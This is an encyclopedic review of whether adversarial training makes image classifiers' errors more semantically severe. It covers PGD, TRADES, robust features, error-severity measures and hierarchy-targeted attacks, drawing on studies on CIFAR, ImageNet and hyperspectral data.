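# Semantic errors of adversarially trained image classifiers and the loss of relations between classes

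## Adversarial training, class relations and semantic errors

Adversarial training is a method of making image classifiers resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. People usually cannot see these changes, but they can make an ordinary classifier label a cat as something else. A classifier trained this way is called a robust model, although it resists only attacks of limited size and often fails against those too. A standard model is trained only on unchanged images.

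A semantic error is a wrong answer whose class is distant in meaning from the correct one, such as labelling a cat as a truck. Labelling it as a dog is a more understandable mistake. Some researchers hold that adversarial training makes the remaining mistakes more likely to be semantic errors, because it destroys what the network had learned about which classes resemble each other. Others have measured the opposite effect on these mistakes.

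### From pixels to predictions

A neural network classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The next-to-last layer holds a list of numbers, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) follows a common convention in calling each of these numbers a feature. Write the whole list for an image x as h(x). A final linear layer then gives every class k a score, its logit:

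$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here w_k is a list of weights belonging to class k and b_k is a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with four classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog, −1 for car and −2 for truck. Softmax converts these to the probabilities 0.718, 0.264, 0.013 and 0.005. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, about 0.72.

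A confusion matrix collects the predictions over a whole test set. The one below uses invented counts, with 100 images of each class.

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog | 14 | 84 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 88 | 11 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 9 | 89 |

Each row shows how the model classified the images of one class. Correct answers are on the diagonal, and the other cells contain the 59 errors. In 50 of these (about 85%), the wrong label is still in the right superclass (animals or vehicles). If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only a third would be in the right superclass. This baseline depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so a random wrong answer for a cat is another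 animal five times out of nine.

### What it means to have learned class relations

In ordinary training, the target is usually a one-hot label, with probability 1 on the true class and 0 on all the rest. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for such a label reduces to −log p_y, where y is the true class. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that this set-up ignores how classes relate. A network still learns that cats are like dogs, because they share fur, ears and legs, and a feature that responds to one tends to respond to the other.

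Researchers look for these relations in several places. One is the probabilities of the wrong classes. In the example above, dog gets about fifty times as much probability as truck. Another is the distance between features. Averaging h(x) over all cat images gives a cat centre, which should be closer to the dog centre than to the truck centre if the network has learned the relation. A third is the last layer's weights. If w_cat and w_dog point in similar directions, a change in the features that raises the cat logit usually raises the dog logit too.

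These signs can disagree. In the example, tripling every logit raises the probability of cat from 0.72 to 0.95 and lowers that of dog to 0.05, but does not change the features or the ranking of the classes. A model can therefore appear from its output probabilities to have lost a relation that is still present in its features.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change δ stays within a fixed limit. This limit is called the perturbation budget ε and is measured with a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attack can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Values of ε under different norms are not directly comparable. The common setting for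 CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which papers write as 8/255 or 0.031 when they rescale pixels to between 0 and 1.

The standard way to find such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is central to the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
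2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every pixel value the direction that makes the loss grow.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region if it has left it. For the ℓ∞ norm this just means clipping.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

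$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

With ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might change a pixel value from 120 to 123. If the gradient stays positive, the next three steps raise it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection then reduces 129 to 128. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the unchanged image.

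This version is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on the true class without aiming for a particular wrong class. A targeted attack instead picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss for t, so the same procedure pushes an image of a cat towards "truck". The difference matters for semantic errors because an untargeted attack mostly shows which wrong class is easiest to reach, while a targeted attack shows whether a distant class can be reached at all.

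PGD can miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues checked how much it misses by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers, so they treated PGD as close to the strongest possible attack that uses only gradients. They did not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

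$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the expectation runs over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. In practice the two alternate: for each small batch of images, PGD finds adversarial examples against the current network, and then one gradient step adjusts θ to lower the loss on them, with the original labels. A perturbed cat keeps the label "cat". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, still give this as the common formulation.

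Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a 7-step attack with step size 2 and ε = 8. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged test images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack (its robust accuracy). With standard training, a wide network of the same family reached 95.2% on unchanged images. So a robust model makes more errors on unchanged images than a standard one, which must be taken into account when comparing their errors.

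With x replaced by x + δ, the loss still depends only on the probability of the true class, so it does not reflect relations between classes. An attack on a cat image that moves probability from cat to dog gives the same loss as one that moves the same amount from cat to truck.

### TRADES

The other training objective that recurs in this literature does look at the wrong classes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts: the images it gets wrong anyway, and the images it gets right that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a permitted change can tip them over. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

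$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\right)$$

L_CE is cross-entropy on the unchanged image, and f(x) is the full list of softmax probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p_k log(p_k / q_k) over all classes k. The true label appears only in the first term. The second term is smallest when the output is the same before and after the attack, whatever that output is.

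In the earlier example, the model gives a cat image probabilities of 0.718 for cat, 0.264 for dog, 0.013 for car and 0.005 for truck. If an attack cuts cat to 0.50 and raises dog to 0.45, car to 0.03 and truck to 0.02, the divergence is about 0.10. If the attack swaps the dog and truck values, the divergence is about 0.91. Cross-entropy on the attacked image is 0.69 in both cases. TRADES therefore penalises a shift towards truck much more heavily than a shift towards dog, provided that the output on the unchanged image already favours dog over truck. If the output on the unchanged image has become flat, the penalty will preserve that flatness.

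The weight β sets the balance between the terms. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, while *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and many other papers use β. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and accuracy on unchanged images fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. They set it to 6 for larger networks, and papers such as *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, still use that value.

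### Robust and non-robust features

Why would resistance to tiny changes have anything to do with cats and trucks? The usual answer goes through a theory of what classifiers rely on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature more broadly than above, as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary images:

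$$\mathbb{E}\,(y \cdot f(x)) \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is a robust feature if some correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left(\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right) \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. "Furriness" might be a robust feature, while a faint texture that is correlated with cats, but that an attacker can reverse by changing each pixel slightly, is non-robust. Standard training doesn't favor either kind, since both lower the loss, but adversarial training favors robust features because the inner attack reverses the correlation between every non-robust feature and the label.

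To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it did well on the original test set, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can arise from causes other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit a blind spot of one network "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are.

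Even if the account is right, it does not settle whether adversarial training should strengthen or weaken the relations between classes. People see robust features but not non-robust ones, so a model that relies on robust features should make errors that people find sensible. But adversarial training also discards information, some of which may have linked similar classes. Cross-class features, such as wheels for cars and trucks, may be among the information lost.

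### Measuring how bad an error is

*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) uses two of the three recurring measures of error severity. One is the same-superclass share, the fraction of a model's errors in which the predicted class belongs to the true class's superclass. The paper's dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five, so if errors were random, 4 in 99 would fall in the true class's superclass.

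Their other measure is path similarity in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree-like hierarchy of "is a kind of" links. The language-processing toolkit NLTK computes it as 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of links on the shortest path between two words. Dog and cat are four links apart, meeting at "carnivore", so they score 0.2, as NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows. Dog and car meet only at "whole", a very general term for an object. Dog reaches it in five links, by way of "domestic animal". Car takes seven, by way of "container" in the chain that Sedinkina and Zhekova print in *Language Processing and Python*. Dog and car are therefore twelve links apart and score 1/13, or about 0.08.

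The third measure is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the most specific node in a class hierarchy that covers both the true and the predicted class. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, define a node's height as the number of links down to its furthest leaf. Put the four example classes in a tree with "animal" and "vehicle" under a single root, and the measures for an image of a dog come out like this:

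| Measure | Dog labelled as cat | Dog labelled as car |
|---|---|---|
| Same superclass | Yes | No |
| WordNet path similarity | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Height of lowest common ancestor | 1 | 2 |

Bertinetto and colleagues stress that the number of classes under a node grows exponentially with the node's height, so a difference of one level is large in a big hierarchy.

Mistake severity usually means the average height over errors only, and this average can mislead. Suppose model A makes 50 errors at height 1 and 50 at height 2, for an average of 1.5. Model B makes all the same errors and another 100 at height 1. Its average is lower, at 1.25, even though it corrects none of A's errors. Karthik and colleagues found that the apparent gains of some hierarchy-aware classifiers came largely from additional low-height errors. Robust models make extra errors on unchanged images, so their averages can mislead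 in the same way. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) avoids this problem by reporting the number of errors at every level alongside the average.

None of these three measures uses the image itself. WordNet was built from word meanings, so it places birds closer to frogs than to aeroplanes, but a bird against a blue sky may look more like an aeroplane. An error can therefore be severe by all three measures even if a person would make the same error with a blurred image.

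### The claim and its parts

The strong form of the claim has three parts that researchers can test separately: robust models confidently predict implausible classes when they err, standard models make plausible errors, and adversarial training causes this difference by erasing class relations.

- Where errors land: whether a robust model's wrong predictions are further from the truth than a standard model's, by one of the measures above.
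- How confident the errors are: a cat labelled as a truck with probability 0.3 is a different failure from the same label with probability 0.95.
- Whether class relations are lost: whether the wrong-class probabilities, feature distances and classifier weights still place cat nearer to dog than to truck.

Any one of these could hold without the others. A network might keep its features well ordered and still classify a cat as a truck under a strong enough attack, or it might lose the ordering but have such low confidence in all its predictions that it makes no confident errors. The answers may also depend on the test images. The two models have the same task on unchanged photographs, but a standard model misclassifies nearly every image under a PGD attack at the usual perturbation budget, so its errors include easy images that the robust model still classifies correctly.

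The evidence conflicts. Some studies find that after adversarial training, a classifier's errors are less sensible and the relations between classes are weaker. Others find that errors stay among similar classes, the class hierarchy inside the network is clearer, and confidence is lower.

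## Which wrong class standard and robust models choose

Abreu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that adversarial training makes errors more severe. Their robust model's wrong answers were considerably further from the correct class than those of a standard model of the same design. But several other groups report that robust models mostly confuse similar classes. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups compared the errors with different baselines, and because some counted severe errors as a share of all errors and others as a share of all images.

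### More severe errors on CIFAR-100

Abreu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in six ways on CIFAR-100. Two of the models were baselines, one standard and one ordinary robust model. To bring similar classes closer together inside the network, they trained the other four against a targeted attack. For each image, the target was a random one of the five classes closest to the true class in WordNet, so the attack might push an image of a maple towards the oak class.

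| Model | Training | ε (ℓ2) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged images | None | 200 |
| Robust | Untargeted attack | 1 | 200 |
| Low-ε semantic | Attack aimed at a similar class | 1 | 200 |
| High-ε semantic | Attack aimed at a similar class | 2.5 | 200 |
| Split-label semantic | As above, with the label half true class and half target class | 2.5 | 300 |
| Staged | Split-label training, then unchanged images | 2.5, then none | 200 + 100 |

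On unchanged test images, the standard model made the mildest errors of the six models, and the robust model did considerably worse. The robust model also did worse under untargeted attacks with ε between 1.5 and 2, well beyond its training budget of 1. Perturbations of this size can be visible. In one example, the perturbation adds a recognisable wheel to a ship, and the network labels the image an automobile.

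Aiming the training attack at similar classes did not reduce error severity by itself. With ε = 1, the attacks often failed to reach their target early in training, and raising ε to 2.5 did not reduce severity either. Splitting the label helped slightly, but the split-label model still made more severe errors than the standard one. Label splitting is the only one of these changes that rewards the network for giving some probability to a similar class.

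The staged model did better, recovering some of the performance lost on unchanged images and making the mildest errors of all six models under strong attack. Abreu and colleagues then tested it and the two baselines on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 types of ordinary corruption, such as blur and altered contrast, at five strengths. The table gives the number of corruption types on which each model had the highest share of errors within the right superclass.

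| Corruption strength | Standard | Robust | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Highest | 4 | 6 | 9 |

At the highest strength of damage, the staged model beat the standard model on 15 of the 19 damage types. The robust model never came first on lightly damaged images, but it came first more often than the standard model on heavily damaged ones. Its errors are therefore not always more severe than the standard model's.

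The overall result goes against the idea that robust features lead to sensible errors. Abreu and colleagues' method worked only once the last stage of training let the network use non-robust features again. They suggest that the earlier stage had organised those features by similarity, or that non-robust features carry information about similarity even without that stage.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one architecture. The main results are in plots, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine. The staged model also trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 for the baselines. Its last 100 epochs included no attacks, so it is probably much less resistant to them than the robust model.

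### Counting per error and per image

Both measures in this experiment are averages over errors, which can make a robust model look bad because it gets the easy images right. In a hypothetical attack on 100 images, the standard model gets all of them wrong, but 60 of its answers are in the right superclass. The robust model gets only 50 wrong, with 20 of those in the right superclass.

| | Standard | Robust |
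|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors within the superclass | 60 | 20 |
| Severe errors (outside it) | 40 | 30 |
| Severe errors as a share of errors | 40% | 60% |
| Severe errors as a share of images | 40% | 30% |

The robust model looks worse than the standard model when severe mistakes are counted per error and better when they are counted per image, and both figures are correct. People affected by the classifier's mistakes will mostly care about the per-image figure, because it reflects how many severe mistakes the model makes. The per-error figure is closer to measuring whether the model still represents which classes are alike, but it compares the two models on different sets of images, because each is scored only on the images it misclassifies.

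The 50 images that the robust model gets wrong are presumably the harder ones. If 30 of the standard model's 40 severe errors are also on those images, the two models do equally badly on them. The whole per-error gap then comes from the 50 easier images, where the standard model makes 40 mild errors and 10 severe ones and the robust model makes none. If only 20 of the standard model's severe errors are on the hard images, the robust model does worse on them, with 30 severe errors to the standard model's 20, even though it makes fewer overall. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the models image by image.

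Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the standard model misclassified 94.1% of images and the robust model 70.3%. The number of severe errors per image is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are severe, so the robust model would make fewer severe errors under this attack unless its severe share was more than 1.34 times the standard model's.

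On unchanged images, however, the standard model had the lower error rate, at 20.9% against 32.2% for the robust model. The robust model would therefore make fewer severe errors only if the share of its errors that are severe were below about two-thirds of the standard model's share. Amerehi and Healy also write that all their models made similar types of mistakes, but they grouped errors by properties of the image, such as pose or style, and did not compare which wrong classes the models chose.

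*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that standard networks misclassified almost every CIFAR-100 image under untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255. Nearly 25% of the errors stayed in the correct superclass, about six times the 4% expected from random errors. The remaining errors were severe, roughly 75 per 100 images. A robust model that classified 25 of those 100 images correctly would make no more severe errors than this, even if all its mistakes were severe.

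This does not explain away the result of Abreu and colleagues on unchanged images. Robust models usually make more errors than standard models on these images, and a larger share of the errors made by their robust model were severe, so it almost certainly made more severe errors by either count.

It may not explain their result under strong attack either. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks at several ℓ2 budgets. The standard network's accuracy was 0% at ε = 0.5. The robust network, trained at that budget, had an accuracy of 65% at 0.5, 36% at 1 and 3% at 2. If the CIFAR-100 networks behaved similarly, both were wrong on nearly every image near the top of the range that Abreu and colleagues tested, and the two ways of counting would give almost the same result. The distinction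 matters most at moderate budgets, where only the standard model is wrong on nearly every image.

### Errors among similar classes

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained robust models on six datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each model with PGD and computed its confusion matrix. The matrices are roughly symmetric, so a model that often labels cats as dogs also often labels dogs as cats. The classes in such pairs usually look alike or belong to the same superclass. On SVHN, the models often confuse 6 and 8. Errors between superclasses are rare. On STL-10, which like CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, the model almost never labels a dog as a truck.

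Other studies of CIFAR-10 report similar results. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes an adversarially trained network that misclassifies planes, cars, ships and trucks as one another more often than as animals. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averages the confusion matrices of 19 models under attack and finds that most errors occur within certain pairs of classes. Some pairs are close in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others mainly share a background: plane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird.

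Confusing the two classes in any of these pairs counts as a mild error because they share a superclass, even where the model may have relied on the sky or the grass. Tian and colleagues made the most vulnerable class more robust by changing the background of its images, which suggests that backgrounds matter. An error within the superclass is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the animals themselves.

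Errors on CIFAR-10 can also look sensible by chance. Random wrong answers stay in the right superclass five times in nine for animals and three times in nine for vehicles, and robust models fail more often on animals. For a model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, Tian and colleagues report class accuracies under PGD that average 43% for animals and 66% for vehicles. With that mix of failures, random wrong answers would stay within the superclass 49% of the time. Finding that most errors stay within the superclass therefore means much less on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

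The models almost never label dogs as trucks, which is harder to attribute to chance. But these confusion matrices come from robust models, and a standard model's errors could be even milder.

Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications*, did compare the two kinds of model. They subtracted the confusion matrix of a standard model from that of a robust one and took the absolute value of every cell:

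$$G = |C_{robust} - C_{standard}|$$

A large value in the cat–dog cell means adversarial training has changed how often the model labels cats as dogs. Terzi and colleagues then correlated G with the distance between the classes. They estimated this distance with a linear classifier on the pixels for MNIST and with WordNet for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Correlation between G and class distance |
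|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.22 |

The negative values mean that the biggest changes are between close classes. Terzi and colleagues conclude that robust networks lose fine distinctions, such as those between man, boy, woman and girl in CIFAR-100. The correlation is weaker where WordNet doesn't reflect how similar classes look. This is the case for birds and aeroplanes, where the CIFAR-10 matrices show a clear gap.

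Their explanation of the minus sign suggests that they included the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the correct answers. The diagonal would produce some negative correlation even if the additional errors were spread at random, because every class is at distance zero from itself and a robust model is less accurate on unchanged images.

A simpler test by Terzi and colleagues avoids this problem by training networks to tell apart just two CIFAR-10 classes. Adversarial training harmed a cat–dog classifier far more than an aeroplane–horse classifier. When one class was also much rarer than the other, the adversarially trained cat–dog network never did better than guessing.

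This seems to contradict Abreu and colleagues, but adversarial training can mostly blur similar classes without lowering the average severity of errors, if the standard model's errors were mild enough to begin with. Suppose a standard model gets 20 of 100 unchanged CIFAR-100 images wrong, with 10 of the errors in the right superclass, and a robust model gets 40 wrong, with 16 in the right superclass. Of the 20 additional errors, 6 (30%) are in the right superclass, far above the 4% expected by chance, so the additional errors do cluster among similar classes. Yet the share of all errors that are in the right superclass falls from 50% to 40%.

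With numbers like these, the robust model's errors can be more severe on average than the standard model's, even though they are far from random and most of the fine distinctions it loses are between similar classes. Average severity falls only if the additional errors are more concentrated within the superclass than the standard model's errors were, and a correlation with class distance does not show whether they are.

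### How sensible a standard model's errors are

Standard models also tend to choose similar classes when an attack succeeds. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied seven well-known ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, without adding adversarial training. They made adversarial examples on one network and recorded what the other networks predicted. Among the examples that fooled another network, 71% received a label already in that network's top five for the unchanged image.

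They also grouped the classes into collections from the ImageNet hierarchy and counted how often the wrong label was in the same collection as the correct one. The last column below shows the share that random errors would give.

| Collection | Classes | Errors within the collection | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
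| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Large collections score higher partly because they contain more wrong answers to choose from, but even small collections score far above chance. Tian and colleagues found the same broad pattern in robust models. Confusing similar classes under attack is therefore not specific to adversarial training, and finding it in a robust model does not show that the training improved anything.

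The wrong class also depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) ran seven attacks on four standard ImageNet networks, using 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly. One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the nearest decision boundary, the border in image space where the predicted class changes. In almost every case it just swapped the network's top two classes, and it never pushed the original class below third place. An attack by Carlini and Wagner that also keeps the perturbation small had much the same effect. PGD and the fast gradient sign method caused much more severe errors.

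The likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss on the true class for all of its steps, even after the label has changed, rather than searching for the nearest boundary. A standard model's boundaries are close to the image, so an attack at the usual budget can go far beyond them, while the same budget may only just reach a robust model's boundary. Testing both models at the same ε is fair as a test of security, but the attack is stronger relative to the standard model's boundaries, which may explain some of that model's severe errors.

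### Classes that attract errors

A superclass count can also mislead when one class attracts errors from everywhere. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure this with a class false positive score:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\text{number of errors in which the model predicts } c}{\text{number of all errors}}$$

Medi and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 class by how often robust models with several architectures wrongly chose it. The average score across the ten classes is 0.1. On unchanged images, "airplane" and "cat" scored highest. Bird, deer and dog had the lowest accuracy, but the models gave those labels to relatively few images of other classes. Under PGD, the models misclassified deer most often, and they labeled a large share of the misclassified images from other classes "cat".

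Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the region of images labelled "cat" has a complicated shape and borders almost every other class. If so, labelling a dog as a cat and labelling a truck as a cat may be the same kind of failure, but the superclass measure would count the first as mild and the second as severe. When the class that attracts the most errors is an animal, errors on animals will look more sensible than errors on vehicles, whatever the model has learned about how the classes relate.

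Standard models can have such attractors too. Mopuri and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. With one of these patterns, GoogLeNet assigned 50,000 images to only 17% of the available classes.

In the most extreme case, classifiers of satellite and aerial images mistook many classes for the same one after adversarial training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*. Hyperspectral images record up to hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for every pixel instead of three colours. In the Pavia University dataset, the class chosen wrongly was "Meadows", and bare soil contributed a disproportionate share of the errors. In the Salinas dataset, it was a class of grapes.

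They attribute this to how attacks distort the spectrum. Meadows and bare soil normally reflect light differently, but a perturbed spectrum of bare soil starts to resemble vegetation. The average angle between the spectrum of bare soil and those of the other classes, a standard measure of how distinct a spectrum is, fell from 70.7° to 54.2° under attack. One of their remedies gives more weight during training to classes with similar spectra and to rare classes. It raised accuracy under 50-step PGD on the Pavia data from 75.3% to 81.9%.

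The collapse did not occur on EuroSAT and SAT-4, two sets of optical satellite images, where errors after adversarial training were spread more evenly. The collapse is therefore a poor guide to errors on ordinary photographs, but it shows that adversarial training can produce errors that are neither random nor explained by similarity in meaning between classes.

### Both models on the same images

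Paiton and colleagues compared the standard and robust models on the same 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which both models classified correctly. For each image and model, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50. They recorded the wrong class that each perturbation led to.

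To measure how varied these classes were, they used entropy. If q_k is the share of perturbations that lead to class k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is zero if every perturbation leads to the same wrong class and highest if all wrong classes are equally common. In the ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training raised entropy for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for birds and ships. For cats it rose from 1.56 to 1.97, and for deer from 1.41 to 1.98. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the classes near an image have "less alignment with semantic proximity" after adversarial training.

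This gives the claim limited support in a setting where the per-image objection does not apply. The effect was weaker in a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, where entropy rose for only six of the ten classes and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cats. Averaged over all ten classes, entropy rose by 0.18 for the smaller network and by 0.07 for the larger one.

Entropy also ignores which classes are involved. If half the perturbations of a cat image lead to "dog" and half to "frog", the entropy is the same as if they led to "dog" and "truck". A robust model could have higher entropy just by spreading its errors over more kinds of animal.

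The 50 perturbations also differ in size between the two models. People can notice the robust model's perturbations from about the twentieth onwards, while the standard model's remain hard to see even at the fiftieth. Some of the robust model's distant classes therefore come from images that have visibly changed. Paiton and colleagues found that the perturbations had added wheel-like shapes to ships that the robust model labelled as cars.

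## Attacks aimed at distant classes and defences built on a hierarchy

Untargeted attacks usually change the prediction to a similar class, as Ozbulak and colleagues found on ImageNet, but an attacker might still be able to make a classifier label a cat as a truck. To test this, researchers aim attacks at classes outside the true superclass, and some have built defences against such attacks.

### Trying every distant class

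In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) run a targeted PGD attack on each class outside the true superclass in turn, until one succeeds or none is left. For a maple in CIFAR-100, this can take 95 attacks. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) save time by starting with the distant class that already has the highest logit. They compared a standard and a robust network of the same design on CIFAR-100, using 100-step attacks with ε = 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still placed in the right superclass.

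| Attack | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% |
| All distant classes in turn | 0.0% | 25.4% |

The last row shows that an attack can push every image on the standard network, and about three quarters of images on the robust one, into a distant class. At this budget, adversarial training makes severe errors harder to force, but the robust network loses another 18 images in 100 when the attack aims at distant classes. Those images show what a determined attacker can do, while the middle row measures where an ordinary attack leads. The 25.4% is an upper limit because PGD can miss perturbations that exist.

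The attacker rarely needs to try many classes. Targeting only the distant class with the highest logit cut the robust network's figure to 28.2%. Kumano and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, but their superclasses contain fewer than two classes on average, so predicting a class outside the correct superclass is not necessarily a severe error.

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) choose a single target for each class in advance. They feed the class names to a language model such as BERT, or to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and compare the lists of numbers it produces for each name. The most similar class is the easy target and the least similar is the hard one. WordNet can also measure similarity, but it gives many distant classes the same score, and the targets it picked as least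 similar were easier to hit on average than CLIP's (44% against 39%).

They tested three standard ImageNet networks. PGD hit both kinds of target at least 99% of the time. The weaker Carlini and Wagner attack hit CLIP's similar targets on 26% to 47% of images, depending on the network, but its dissimilar targets on only 1% to 9%. The networks therefore place similar classes closer together, but a strong attack hides this because it reaches nearly every target. For the same reason, the 0% for the standard network in the table above shows that the network is fragile, not that it has lost its class relations.

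*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds class distance into the perturbation budget. Under its measure of size, a change towards a distant class in WordNet is smaller than a similar change towards a close one, so the budget allows more changes towards distant classes. A model that confuses a foxhound with a fire engine therefore has lower robust accuracy than one that confuses two breeds of hound.

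### Three attacks that follow a hierarchy

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) changes the loss inside PGD instead of trying targets one by one. It uses iNaturalist-H, a collection of wildlife photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level biological tree. Two species of the same genus meet at height 1, and two from different kingdoms meet only at the root, at height 7.

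Write d(y,k) for the height at which classes y and k meet. The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) compares the true class only with classes up to height h:

$$L_{LHA@h} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k:\, d(y,k) \le h} e^{z_k}}$$

The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) compares it only with classes at height h or above:

$$L_{GHA@h} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k = y \text{ or } d(y,k) \ge h} e^{z_k}}$$

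GHA@1 includes every class, so it is ordinary PGD. The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) treats each group at height h as one class, and uses the highest logit in the group as the group's logit, Z:

$$L_{NHA@h} = -\log \frac{e^{Z_Y}}{\sum_n e^{Z_n}}, \qquad Z_n = \max_{k \in n} z_k$$

where Y is the group that contains y. PGD then maximises whichever loss the attacker has chosen.

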